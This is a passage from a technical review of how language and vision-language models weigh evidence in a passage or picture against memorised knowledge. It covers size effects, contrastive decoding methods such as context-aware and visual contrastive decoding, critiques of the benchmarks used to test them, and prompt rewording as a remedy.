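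When no text preceded the question, the correct answer's logit also rose with model size, with an exponent of about 0.13. Both changes favour memory, but neither measures the parametric answer rate, because a pull of 2.30 logits can still be enough to put the false answer first.

### Larger models as compressors

Long prompts take a lot of compute to process, so some systems use one language model to compress a passage into a few vectors and another, the decoder, to reconstruct the text from them. *When Less is More* (2026) tested whether larger compressors preserve a passage more faithfully. It trained compressors from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families in the same way and paired each with the same eight-billion-parameter decoder.

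Some of the passages contained altered facts, such as Einstein being born in France. After compression, the system had to choose between the passage's answer and alternatives that fit general knowledge. The table gives the share of questions on which it chose the passage's answer, except in the last column, which gives accuracy on ordinary web text, where the questions tested details such as who did what to whom. The labels 4×, 16× and 64× mean the compressed version was that many times shorter.

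| Compressor | Altered facts, 4× | Altered facts, 16× | Altered facts, 64× | Ordinary text, 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83% | 82% | 52% | 75% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 83% | 82% | 56% | 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 84% | 83% | 62% | 82% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83% | 81% | 61% | 73% |
| Qwen3 32B | 74% | 67% | 52% | 57% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 83% | 78% | 53% | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 82% | 62% | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 73% | 70% | 57% | 61% |
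| Llama 3.2 90B | 71% | 65% | 53% | 56% |

Accuracy peaked at three or four billion parameters and was clearly lower for the largest compressors, except at 64× compression, where the smallest did just as badly. Word overlap, the usual measure of reconstruction, did not reveal the problem, because a text can match the original almost word for word and still give the wrong birthplace. At 4× compression, overlap was highest for the largest model in each family.

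*When Less is More* calls this "knowledge overwriting", and the name fits some of its examples, such as a "blue-banded bee" that became a "honey bee". But the last column suggests that memory is only part of the cause. On ordinary web text, accuracy fell by 25 points between the 4B and 32B Qwen3 compressors, compared with 16 points on altered facts at the same compression. The web-text questions were about relations within the passage, which a model usually can't answer from memory. The largest compressors therefore lose detail in general, and the study can't show whether memory replaced a particular fact or the vectors never held it.

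### One behaviour with two scores

In both the entrainment and compression studies, the largest models tend to rely more on what they already know, and whether that is an improvement depends on the task. Larger models look more reliable in the entrainment study and less reliable in the compression study, mostly because the two studies score answers differently. If a passage says Einstein was born in France and the model answers Germany, Kukreja and colleagues would count this as resistance to misinformation. The compression study counts it as an error, because a compressor is supposed to preserve what the passage states.

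ConflictBank, a 2024 dataset by Su and colleagues, is harder to reconcile with this. It was built from Wikidata and contains 533,000 claims with supporting evidence. Triedman and Shmatikov summarise its results as showing that larger models are "more susceptible to knowledge conflicts" than smaller ones in the same family. "Susceptible" could mean that larger models follow false evidence more often, or that conflicts disturb their answers more in either direction. If it means the first, the trend in ConflictBank is the opposite of the one in the entrainment results.

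Even then, both findings could be right, because Kukreja and colleagues used one bare sentence, while ConflictBank also supplies evidence for its claims. Xie and colleagues found that models that resisted a crude name swap accepted a well-supported passage. A larger model may be better both at rejecting a bare assertion and at following an argument. ConflictBank also found that larger models favour later evidence, so part of a size effect could come from passage order.

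### Larger VLMs and altered counts

Vo and colleagues found that larger VLMs relied more on memory in the Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL families, where the larger model's bias rate on VLMBias was about 1.26 times the smaller one's. They did not find this in the Molmo family, whose training included pointing at objects in pictures. In the table, "other" is what remains after subtracting the correct and the expected answers.

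| Model | Correct | Expected | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 12.15% | 58.96% | 28.89% |
| Pixtral Large | 13.60% | 72.31% | 14.09% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 16.62% | 52.56% | 30.82% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 13.87% | 67.94% | 18.19% |
| Molmo 7B | 38.39% | 32.80% | 28.81% |
| Molmo 72B | 36.39% | 23.92% | 39.69% |

The bias rate is misleading here. In Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, it rose by 13 and 15 points from the smaller model to the larger, but accuracy changed by less than three points. The larger models gave fewer stray answers and more expected ones instead. In Molmo, the larger model gave fewer expected answers and more stray ones, so its lower bias rate doesn't mean that it counted better. Accuracy didn't change much in any of the three pairs.

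Vo and colleagues suggest that more knowledge leads to more bias. They point out that their five closed models, presumably much larger, had an average bias rate of 75.70%, compared with 62.94% for the four Pixtral and Qwen models. Their later tests count against this, because GPT-5 and Grok-4 had bias rates of 57.36% and 54.32% and are unlikely to know less than their predecessors.

Alzahrani and colleagues found the opposite trend on CounterCount. In three of the four open model families they tested at several sizes, larger models were more accurate on altered pictures and gave the usual count less often. In the fourth, Gemma 3, larger models did worse on both measures. The lower scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna are weak evidence about size, because their developers have not published how large these models are.

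The two studies share no model family, so they don't contradict each other directly. CounterCount's models are mostly newer, and its pictures leave more room for improvement. On VLMBias, the four Pixtral and Qwen models almost never counted an animal's extra leg, so accuracy could hardly fall further with size. If size improves both the recall of usual counts and the detection of unusual ones, larger models would answer from memory more often when the change is hard to detect and from the picture more often when it is easy. This would reconcile the results, but testing it would require running the same model families on both benchmarks.

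### A control for reading ability

Programmers use UML class diagrams to plan software. In these diagrams, an arrow from one box to another can mean that the first is a kind of the second. Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*, drew diagrams in which the elephant is a kind of mammal, then reversed the arrow so that the mammal is a kind of elephant. They asked the models which relation each diagram showed, explaining the symbols in the prompt and telling the models to ignore outside knowledge.

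When the arrow was reversed, accuracy in the Qwen3-VL family rose with model size, from 21.74% at two billion parameters to 32.23% at four billion, 76.14% at eight billion and 80.29% at 32 billion. In InternVL3.5, another open family, the smallest model did best, at 39.06%, while the models with four, eight and 38 billion parameters scored 1.66%, 15.00% and 18.79%.

In a control test, the researchers replaced the names with initials, so that "Dog" became "D" and general knowledge no longer suggested an answer. InternVL's four-billion-parameter model then read the arrow correctly in only 12.40% of cases and the eight-billion one in 49.23%, no better than guessing yes or no. The two-billion model also failed this test and could not reliably read the names. Only the largest InternVL model passed both checks, so we can conclude little about memory from the family's apparent decline.

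Reversing the arrow still lowered accuracy by an average of 32.94 points in the four models that passed the control, almost the same as the 33.48 points for all eight open models. Size stopped helping when the task became harder. With three classes and both arrows reversed, Qwen3-VL 32B scored 32.24%, below the 8B model's 44.01% and even the smallest model's 35.08%. GPT-5.4, however, scored 86.05% on these diagrams, above the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini's 65.41%.

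Few other size comparisons include such a check. An animal version of the initials test would use invented creatures with no usual number of legs.

### When memory is the right source

Larger models can also be better at answering from memory when a question requires it. Lietzow and colleagues showed models images of recoloured objects and asked for each object's usual colour. Qwen2.5-VL answered 17.7% correctly with 3 billion parameters and 55.7% with 7 billion. PaliGemma improved from 32.4% with 3 billion to 44.6% with 10 billion.

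A stronger memory or a better understanding of the word "usually" could explain this. The second explanation fits more of the other results. The larger Qwen3-VL models follow the arrow more often when told to go by the diagram, and the larger Qwen2.5-VL model gives the usual colour more often when asked for it. In both cases the larger model is better at using the source the question specifies. If that is the main effect of size, the parametric answer rate should rise or fall with size depending on which source the question specifies.

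Size is not the only influence. LLaVA-NeXT has seven billion parameters, the same as the larger Qwen model, but gave the usual colour in only 21.7% of cases. That is 34 points lower than the larger Qwen model, a gap nearly as large as the one between the two sizes of Qwen.

### Names and photographs by size

Paraselli and colleagues compare text and images most directly, because they asked the same models about a false written statement with either a name or a photograph in the question. The table gives the simple average of the parametric answer rates for their eight questions.

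| Model | Name | Photograph | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.6% | 21.1% | 17.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.3% | 3.3% | −0.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 38.4% | 58.4% | 20.0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 41.6% | 58.0% | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 10.7% | 23.3% | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 31.0% | 42.0% | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 10.2% | 14.2% | 4.0 |

The gap is smaller in the larger models of all three families, though only slightly in Ministral. These averages are rough, because each model has its own set of questions and a question with ten cases counts as much as one with hundreds. In Gemma, most of the change comes from one question, which country a building is in. With a photograph, the rate fell from 83.04% to 2.94%.

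The rates with names do not follow the trend in the older text models. They hardly change with size in Gemma and rise a little in Ministral. In Qwen2.5-VL they triple at the 32-billion-parameter model and then return to their starting level, a peak that size alone seems unlikely to explain. That model also stands out with photographs, so whatever sets it apart probably affects its use of the written statement in general.

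A model family can also show opposite trends on different tasks as size increases. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model was far less likely than the 12-billion one to answer from memory about a photographed building, but on CounterCount the larger Gemma 3 models gave the usual count more often. Similarly, between 7 and 72 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL's gap between names and photographs shrank while its bias rate on VLMBias rose.

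Both trends would fit the idea that quicker recognition helps a model apply a written correction but also makes it recall the usual number of legs sooner. However, the evidence comes from two model families and different sets of pictures, and Qwen's bias rate rose mostly because it gave fewer stray answers.

### What else changes with size

Small and large VLMs can perform differently even when nothing conflicts with memory. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared 19 open models from four families on eight standard benchmarks. They looked for inverse scaling, in which a larger model does worse than a smaller one, and counted a case when the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly within one category.

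They found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons, and the larger model was ahead in 74.8% of the comparisons. Some reversals were large. On jigsaw puzzles, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model scored 84.0% and a 30-billion-parameter one scored 60.0%. When the researchers compared only the smallest and largest models of each family, excluding Molmo 2 because it had a single pair, they found nine cases in 666 comparisons. Between those two sizes, accuracy usually rose and fell several times instead of declining steadily. Two sizes per family, as in the VLMBias comparison, are therefore too few to establish a trend.

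Saxena and colleagues warn that models with the same name may differ in much more than size. For example, Alzahrani and colleagues compared three sizes of Gemma 4, but the 12-billion-parameter model has no vision encoder and the 31-billion one does, so the comparison also changes how the image enters the model. The number of parameters can also be ambiguous. The 30-billion Qwen3-VL model that did badly on jigsaws is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about three billion of its parameters for any one token. Excluding all mixture-of-experts models still left 193 cases.

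On the evidence so far, image resolution looks less important. When Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo doubled the width and height of their diagrams, the open models' average loss from reversing an arrow stayed between 33 and 34 points. But enlarging a finished picture adds no detail, so the test can't show what a model would gain from an encoder that divides the image more finely.

Training can matter far more than size. The two-billion-parameter Moondream got most of the altered animals in VLMBias right, while Qwen2.5-VL 72B got none right. The 7B version of Molmo scored 45.79%, close to the 72B version's 48.90%.

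The text results have a narrower version of the same problem, because Cerebras-GPT's larger models also trained on more text. Their power law therefore combines the effects of size and data. Pythia's models all trained on the same text, so they are the better test of size, and their exponents have the same signs as Cerebras-GPT's. But both families date from 2023 and have had no instruction training.

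Extending the Cerebras-GPT power law to current models gives the wrong prediction. By that law, a false statement should have a pull of only half a logit in a model a hundred times larger than the 13-billion-parameter one. Yet GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are almost certainly much larger than 13 billion parameters, followed a single false sentence at least 98% of the time in Jeripity Venkata's tests. Instruction training and the chat format probably outweigh any effect of size. Fouilhé and colleagues found that later training lowered the rate of remembered answers in one model family and raised it in another, so such training may even reverse the trend with size.

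### A matched experiment

In this evidence, model size has no consistent effect on how much models rely on passages or pictures over memory. The parallel implies that size should shift both in the same direction. These results don't refute it, because almost none of the comparisons varied size alone or tested a model on the same fact in both a passage and a picture.

Saxena and colleagues propose part of the remedy, which is to train VLMs of several sizes with one fully published recipe. For the comparison with text, the experiment would need a few more controls:

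1. Train at least five language models of different sizes on the same text. Connect each to the same vision encoder, at the same resolution, and give them all the same image data and instruction training.
2. Choose facts that every model knows, such as the number of legs on a dog. Contradict each one with a typed statement about a particular dog and, separately, with a picture of that dog, and ask the same question about both.
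3. Repeat the test with invented animals that have no usual number of legs, to measure how well each model reads the statement and counts the legs when memory offers no answer.
4. Report the remembered, evidence-based and other answers separately, so that a drop in stray answers does not look like a stronger memory.
5. Keep one language model fixed and change only the encoder, to see how much of the trend for pictures comes from better vision.

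Size would affect both conflicts alike if the share of remembered answers changed in the same direction for statements and pictures as models grew, even when the test included only numbers of legs that the model could count correctly on an invented animal. If the difference between statements and pictures disappeared only with a better image encoder, the present disagreement would mostly reflect how accurately the models perceive images. The experiment would also be worth running before and after instruction training, because a trend that reversed after training would explain why results from 2023 text models predict so little about current ones.

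## Contrastive decoding for documents and for images

Contrastive decoding changes how a model chooses its words without changing its size or training, so anyone with access to the model's word probabilities can use it. It runs the model twice, once with the evidence and once without it or with a degraded version, and favours the words that the evidence made more likely. Researchers use nearly the same formula for documents and for images, so contrastive decoding is a good test of whether one remedy works for both conflicts.

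### Subtracting what the model would have answered anyway

The version for text is context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced. Let p(y | c, x) be the probability of the next word y given a passage c and a question x, and let p(y | x) be its probability given the question alone. Dividing the first by the second shows how much the passage raised the word's probability. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information between the passage and the word. It is positive if the passage made the word more likely and zero if the passage made no difference. Context-aware decoding multiplies the ordinary probability by the ratio, raised to a power a:

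weight(y) = p(y | c, x) × [p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)]^a

Taking logarithms gives the usual form:

score(y) = (1 + a) log p(y | c, x) − a log p(y | x)

The weights don't add up to one, so a last step rescales them over the whole vocabulary. Setting a = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

Take an invented example with a = 1, where the weight is the squared probability with the passage divided by the probability without it.

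| Answer | With the passage | Without it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40² / 0.80 = 0.20 |
| From the passage | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35² / 0.05 = 2.45 |

The remembered answer was slightly ahead, but now the passage's answer wins by about 12 to 1.

This works only if the passage alone reduces the remembered answer's lead enough. We measure that lead in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. By the formula, the passage must remove more than 1/(1 + a) of the lead, which is half when a = 1. In the example it removed about 95%, taking the odds from 16 to 1 down to 1.14 to 1. The method has no effect if the passage leaves the probabilities unchanged.

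Shi and colleagues set a to 1 for the conflict tests. On NQ-Swap, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave the altered passage's answer in 9.6% of cases without the method and 37.7% with it. On MemoTrap, which asks for a familiar proverb with an unexpected last word, its accuracy rose from 25.8% to 50.6%. All eight models improved on both tests. The instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 11B gained less on NQ-Swap, where it already gave the altered passage's answer in 73.0% of cases without the method and reached only 77.1% with it.

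Shi and colleagues tested seven sizes of OPT model, and the gain on both tests grew with model size. They take this as a sign that larger models rely more on memory. Larger models may also extract more information from a passage, which would widen the difference that the method amplifies. Still, in each of the three families without instruction training, the larger of the two main models followed altered passages slightly less often even without the method.

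### The cost when the passage agrees with memory

Context-aware decoding can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, because it favors answers that the passage makes much more likely, and a passage may add little to the probability of an answer the model would already give. Suppose a passage supports such an answer. The correct answer has a probability of 0.80 with the passage and 0.70 without it, while another name in the passage has 0.10 and 0.005. With a = 1, the weights are 0.91 for the correct answer and 2.00 for the other name, so the method prefers the wrong name.

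Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, found errors of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man*, the model answered "Rashida Jones", as the passage stated, under ordinary sampling. With context-aware decoding, it answered "Zooey Rice", the character's full name.

The comparison covered several methods on six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. NQ-Swap and FaithEval supplied passages that contradict the models' memory, and three other datasets supplied ordinary passages. The table gives average scores out of 100, with the change from ordinary sampling in brackets.

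| Method | Contradicting passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 (+7.8) | 72.6 (−2.1) |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 (+3.2) | 74.8 (+0.1) |
| Random-passage contrast | 66.1 (+5.8) | 74.4 (−0.3) |
| Instructive Decoding | 66.0 (+5.8) | 74.7 (0.0) |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | 67.4 (+7.2) | 75.5 (+0.8) |

AdaCAD adjusts the strength of context-aware decoding according to how much the outputs of the two runs differ. For the second run, random-passage contrast uses a passage from another example, and Instructive Decoding uses the opposite instruction.

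Factorized contrastive decoding, the method that Lee, Park and Lim propose, combines these last two ideas. They point out that context-aware decoding changes two things at once, because removing the passage also means rewriting the instruction to use it. Their method runs the model three times:

1. The full prompt, with the instruction to answer from the passage, gives each word a log-probability L.
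2. The directive view keeps the passage but tells the model to ignore it and use its own knowledge. This gives L_D.
3. The evidence view keeps the instruction but replaces the passage with one from another example. This gives L_E.

Each difference then gets its own strength:

score(y) = L + g_D (L − L_D) + g_E (L − L_E)

They set g_D to 1.0 and g_E to 0.5 after measuring what each change does. Replacing the passage lowered the log-probability of the words the model had chosen about 22 times as much as reversing the instruction did. But the instruction's effect was more specific to conflicts. It was 59% smaller when the passage agreed with memory than when the two conflicted, while the passage's effect was 31% smaller. If memory and passage agree, a model gives the same answer whichever one it uses, so subtracting the directive view changes little. A large weight on the instruction therefore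 does little harm to ordinary answers.

Context-aware decoding gave wrong answers to 7.1% of the ordinary questions that sampling had answered correctly, compared with 3.7% for the factorized method. The extra run alone doesn't explain the improvement, because a version with two random passages also needed three runs and did worse. The factorized method had the best weighted average unless contradicting passages made up more than 82% of the weight, so context-aware decoding may still be preferable where nearly every document corrects the model.

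The gain on contradicting passages ranged from 1.7 points in the smallest Qwen3 model to 10.9 in Llama 3.1 8B. Generation took 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling. The method also makes a model more likely to repeat false claims from a document, and Lee, Park and Lim advise checking a retrieval system's sources before using it.

### Carrying the formula over to images

Before the formula was applied to documents, image generators already used a version of it, called classifier-free guidance, to make a picture match its description more closely. In text, Xiang Lisa Li and co-authors had improved a strong model's writing by subtracting the predictions of a weak one. Shi and colleagues cite both as forerunners.

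Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, cite the same two lines of work. Their method, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), replaces the missing passage with a noisy image:

score(y) = (1 + a) logit(y | image, question) − a logit(y | noisy image, question)

A logit differs from a log-probability only by a constant that is the same for every word, so this is the same calculation as in context-aware decoding. To show why noise is useful, they gave a model a picture of a black banana and gradually added more and more noise to it. The probability of "black" fell, and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green". A noisy image therefore brings out the expectation that the method is meant to subtract.

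Subtraction can also promote absurd words that are even less likely with the noisy image. To prevent this, Leng and colleagues borrowed a plausibility constraint from the work on weak and strong models. A word remains a candidate only if its probability with the clear image is at least β times that of the most likely word. They set β to 0.1.

Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, leave the image out of the second run altogether, and they name context-aware decoding as a forerunner. They found that a model's predictions with and without the image become more alike as a caption gets longer, while objects that aren't in the picture become more common. Their method, M3ID, treats this as forgetting. It assumes that the model's log-probability with the image, L_c, is a mixture of an ideal prediction L* that forgets nothing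 and the prediction without the image, L_u:

L_c = γL* + (1 − γ)L_u

Solving for the ideal prediction gives

L* = L_c + [(1 − γ) / γ] (L_c − L_u)

This is the formula for context-aware decoding with a = (1 − γ)/γ. Favero and colleagues set γ to exp(−λt), where t is the position in the response and λ is the rate of forgetting, so the correction starts near zero and grows with every word. They skip the correction when the model is already confident of the next word. In one example, LLaVA favours "fridge" for a kitchen scene, and M3ID changes this to "toaster", which is in the picture. M3ID reduced the share of hallucinated objects in LLaVA 13B's captions by 25%.

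With this schedule, M3ID suits captioning better than counting. Unless λ is large, it would hardly correct the first word of a response, and that word may be the whole answer when the question is how many legs a dog has.

Other variants also have document and image counterparts. *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (2025) uses a different image in the second run, much as random-passage contrast uses a different passage. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image and adds a misleading instruction. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the image tokens the model attends to least.

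### Whether the image versions work

Most of the evidence for VCD and related methods comes from POPE, the yes-or-no test of which objects a photograph contains. Leng and colleagues report gains of up to 7.4 points in F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and invented objects. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue that such gains have two causes unrelated to hallucination.

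One is a shift towards "yes". The correct answer to half of POPE's questions is "yes", but on one part of the test LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" only 39.2% of the time. VCD raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another part, where the model already answered "yes" too often, VCD made it do so even more, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. A model shown a noisy image tends to answer that the object isn't there, so subtracting the resulting scores favours "yes" whatever the photograph contains.

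Yin and colleagues then built two sham remedies that use no second run. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities are close. The table shows the change in LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy, in percentage points. The absent objects were random, common, or likely to appear alongside the objects in the photograph.

| Method | Random objects | Common objects | Likely companions |
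|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +1.5 | +0.4 | −1.7 |
| SID | +0.8 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Sham: added words | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Sham: close calls become "yes" | +2.5 | +1.5 | 0.0 |

The last column matters most for language priors, because those priors would favor an object that is a likely companion. Contrastive decoding made LLaVA-1.5-7B perform worse in that column.

The other cause is the plausibility constraint. Many studies, including the one by Leng and colleagues, compare their method with random sampling, in which a model sometimes picks an unlikely word. In one case LLaVA gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would produce the wrong answer about one time in eleven. With β at 0.1, the constraint rules out "yes" and the model always answers correctly. This has the same effect as greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word.

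In Yin and colleagues' tests of three models on three sets of questions, the constraint alone raised accuracy under sampling by an average of 1.4 points, and full VCD raised it by 2.0. The constraint therefore accounts for about 70% of the gain, although they conclude that it accounts for nearly all of it. Part of the rest probably comes from the shift towards "yes".

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested whether the correction depends on the error it is meant to fix. They took the POPE questions to which LLaVA-1.5-7B had answered "yes", 257 of them wrongly and 3,453 correctly. A useful correction would lower the score of "yes" more in the wrong cases. VCD instead raised the score in 96.5% of the wrong cases, by an average of 3.32 logits, almost as much as the 3.60 in the correct cases.

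They trace this to the second run. Even when the model had received the noisy image, a classifier could tell from the model's internal vectors whether the object was present, so the subtraction cancels much of that information. Adding one fixed number to the score of "yes" on every question worked better than any of the three contrastive methods, although a fixed number contains no information about any photograph. This reached 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding. The researchers picked the best number on the same questions, which slightly inflates the accuracy.

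They then tested captions instead of yes-or-no questions. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one object that isn't in the photograph, so lower is better.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
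| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding, which needs only one run, did best in all three models. In a last test on LLaVA, Bendre and colleagues replaced the difference between the two runs with random numbers that had the same average and spread. This lowered VCD's errors from 57.2% to 51.4% and left SID's about the same. The random numbers for VCD were small, so the model was doing little more than sampling under the constraint. VCD's real correction therefore caused more errors than almost no correction.

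### Evidence in favour of the contrast

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, accept much of this criticism but argue that it doesn't apply to every method. Their reasoning starts from the formula. Let Δ be a word's score with the real image minus its score in the second run. The contrast then changes the lead of a true word over a false one by

a (Δ_true − Δ_false)

A rise in the false word's score does no harm if the true word's score rises by more. This weakens one of Bendre and colleagues' arguments, that the contrast raises the scores of hallucinated objects more often than it lowers them. If we instead compare the average score changes in their captions, SID raised the scores of real objects more than those of hallucinated ones in all three models, while VCD favoured the hallucinated ones. The comparison is rough because the objects come from different points in the captions,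 but it suggests that the case against VCD is stronger than the case against SID.

Chen and colleagues also tested AvisC, whose second run alters the image tokens according to the attention they receive. AvisC raised the share of "yes" answers from 74.36% to 76.02% when an object was present and lowered it from 8.11% to 7.04% when the object was absent. A general shift towards "yes" would have raised both shares. VCD raised both, and its overall accuracy hardly changed.

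One benchmark isolates the correction, using 2,000 photographs with five possible objects each. The wrong options include things that often appear alongside the objects in the picture. The benchmark uses the word scores from before any constraint is applied, so a method can't gain from greedy decoding or from a preference for "yes". Some methods usually favoured the real objects, while others made strong corrections that also introduced errors. Increasing *a* helped some methods and made others worse.

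Roh, Park and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for the basic idea in *BUZZY*. They gave five recent VLMs multiple-choice questions about images, then asked the same questions without the image and subtracted half of each option's text-only score. This ranks the options exactly as context-aware decoding does with a = 1. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 57.84%, 3.38 points above greedy decoding. VCD also beat greedy decoding in all five models, by 1.4 points on average. Neither of the critics' explanations fits this result easily, since the comparison was with greedy decoding and the questions had no "yes" option to favour.

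Roh and colleagues also found that wrong answers tended to be closer to the model's text-only prediction than correct ones were. We would expect this if the wording of the options had caused some of the errors. But many of the benchmarks' questions are about scientific figures, where a model may rely on the options because it can't interpret the figure.

*Visual Contrastive Self-Distillation* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the contrast during training instead of when the model answers. As the model writes a response, a slowly updated copy of it scores the candidates for each next word twice, once with the image and once with a black image of the same size. The formula combines the two sets of scores, and the model learns to match the result. After training, the model needs only one run per answer.

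The average over seven benchmarks rose for all six models, by 1.86 to 4.80 points. Qwen3-VL-8B went from 72.51% to 76.26%. The method also averaged higher than three other ways of training with the same number of steps, so extra training alone is unlikely to explain the gains.

### Pictures of familiar things that have changed

These image tests are weak evidence of how VCD would handle an altered picture like the five-legged dog. POPE and the caption tests mostly measure whether a model invents objects in ordinary photographs. The black banana is a true conflict between picture and expectation, but Leng and colleagues used it to illustrate their idea, not to test VCD. The formula could fail on altered pictures in two ways, even if it works elsewhere.

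The picture may barely change the model's prediction. Suppose we ask a model how many legs "this dog" has. Without a picture, it gives "four" a probability of 0.97 and "five" 0.005. With a picture of a five-legged dog, the probabilities are 0.96 and 0.008. With a = 1, the weights are 0.95 and 0.01, so "four" still wins. The picture removes only about 9% of the lead "four" has in log probability, and it would have to remove more than half to change the answer. Increasing a to about 11 would reverse the answer, but it would also amplify every accidental difference between the two runs.

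The other danger is that the picture itself triggers the recall. Questions in VLMBias refer to "this animal", and CounterCount showed that a model can recall the usual count without being given a name. Without the picture, nothing identifies the animal, so the model has no particular number to recall, and the second run contains little of the expectation that should be subtracted. The numbers in the next table are again invented. In both rows, a = 1, and the model gives "four" a probability of 0.80 and "five" 0.12 when it has the picture.

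| Question in both runs | "Four", no picture | "Five", no picture | Weight of "four" | Weight of "five" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs of "this animal" | 0.40 | 0.08 | 1.60 | 0.18 |
| Legs of "this dog" | 0.97 | 0.005 | 0.66 | 2.88 |

When the question mentions only an animal, the picture doubles the probability of "four". Contrastive decoding treats this increase as visual evidence, so the lead of "four" grows from about 7 to 1 to about 9 to 1. When the question names the dog, the text-only run already makes "four" likely, so the subtraction removes that advantage and "five" becomes the more likely answer. Contrasting with a run without the image should therefore work better for questions that name the subject, which would be easy to test. Training against a black image has the same weakness, and with unnamed subjects it might even make a model rely more on prior knowledge triggered by the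 picture.

Removing a passage from the prompt rarely removes what triggers the model's memorized answer. The question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" names the tower, so a model without the passage still answers Paris, which is the answer context-aware decoding needs to subtract. *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* relies on a similar condition, that language priors stay the same from one image to the next. This is plausible for general habits of description but false for the prior that dogs have four legs if the other image shows a car.

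Noise might avoid the difficulty if it hid the extra leg but left the dog recognisable. The second run would then output "four" from the model's memory, as it should. Heavier noise would hide the dog too and bring the problem back, so the right amount probably differs from picture to picture.

The plausibility constraint also limits what contrastive decoding can correct. If "four" has a probability of 0.90, "five" is excluded unless its probability is at least 0.09, so the method can't correct a model that is confident enough in a wrong answer. M3ID has a similar limit because it doesn't adjust confident predictions.

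Suitable pictures for a test already exist. Golovanevsky and colleagues chose new colours for Visual CounterFact that differ clearly from the usual ones, avoiding changes such as red to orange, so a subtle edit is unlikely to explain a model's failure. *HoloCount* (2026) includes photorealistic pictures of things like a lobster with one claw, where the count is usually between one and three away from normal.

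CounterCount may be the most useful because every altered picture has a normal partner, which could serve as the input for the second run. The partner triggers the same recall and differs mainly in the number of parts, so it is closer than noise or a blank image to the matched views of factorized decoding. A user's photograph has no such partner, but the test would show whether the altered count affects the final word scores enough for any contrast to recover it. An earlier result suggests it may not. When Vo and colleagues showed leading models a normal and an altered animal side by side, the models nearly always answered that both had the same number of legs. If the two pictures also produce nearly the same scores when shown separately, subtracting one set from the other will leave very little.

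## Prompting, tools and training as remedies

Contrastive decoding requires access to a model's word probabilities, which users of commercial models often don't have. Anyone can reword a prompt or crop a picture, though, and a developer can retrain a model. Rewording strongly affects whether a text model relies on the context or its memory. But on questions about altered pictures, most of these remedies have raised accuracy by only a few points.

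### Rewording the prompt

An early remedy for text models was to ask a different question. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) recommends opinion-based prompts, which present the passage as a narrator's statement and ask for the narrator's opinion. For example, if the model is asked where the narrator thinks the Eiffel Tower is, remembering that it is in Paris doesn't help. The paper also recommends including worked examples that contradict known facts.

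Opinion-based prompts, which ask what a narrator claims, avoid the conflict without resolving it, since the Eiffel Tower can be in Paris while the narrator places it in Tokyo. They suit a user who wants to know what a document claims, but not one who wants to know where the tower is. They also add little for pictures, because a question like "How many legs does this animal have?" is already about the picture, and models often answer from memory anyway.

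Repeating the evidence is another option. In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues took plausible passages that contradicted a model's memory and added an explanation of the disagreement. To control for the added length, they also tested repeating the original passage until it was about as long. Both changes helped when the model had to answer from the passage alone, and repetition worked at least as well as the explanation.

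The explanation lowered accuracy when the model had to answer from memory. Repetition lowered it only mildly in the detailed results, although the paper's abstract calls repetition harmful. With repetition, the remaining errors also tended towards the answer that appeared most often in the prompt. Some of the benefit of repetition may therefore come from how often a claim appears, whether or not it deserves more trust.

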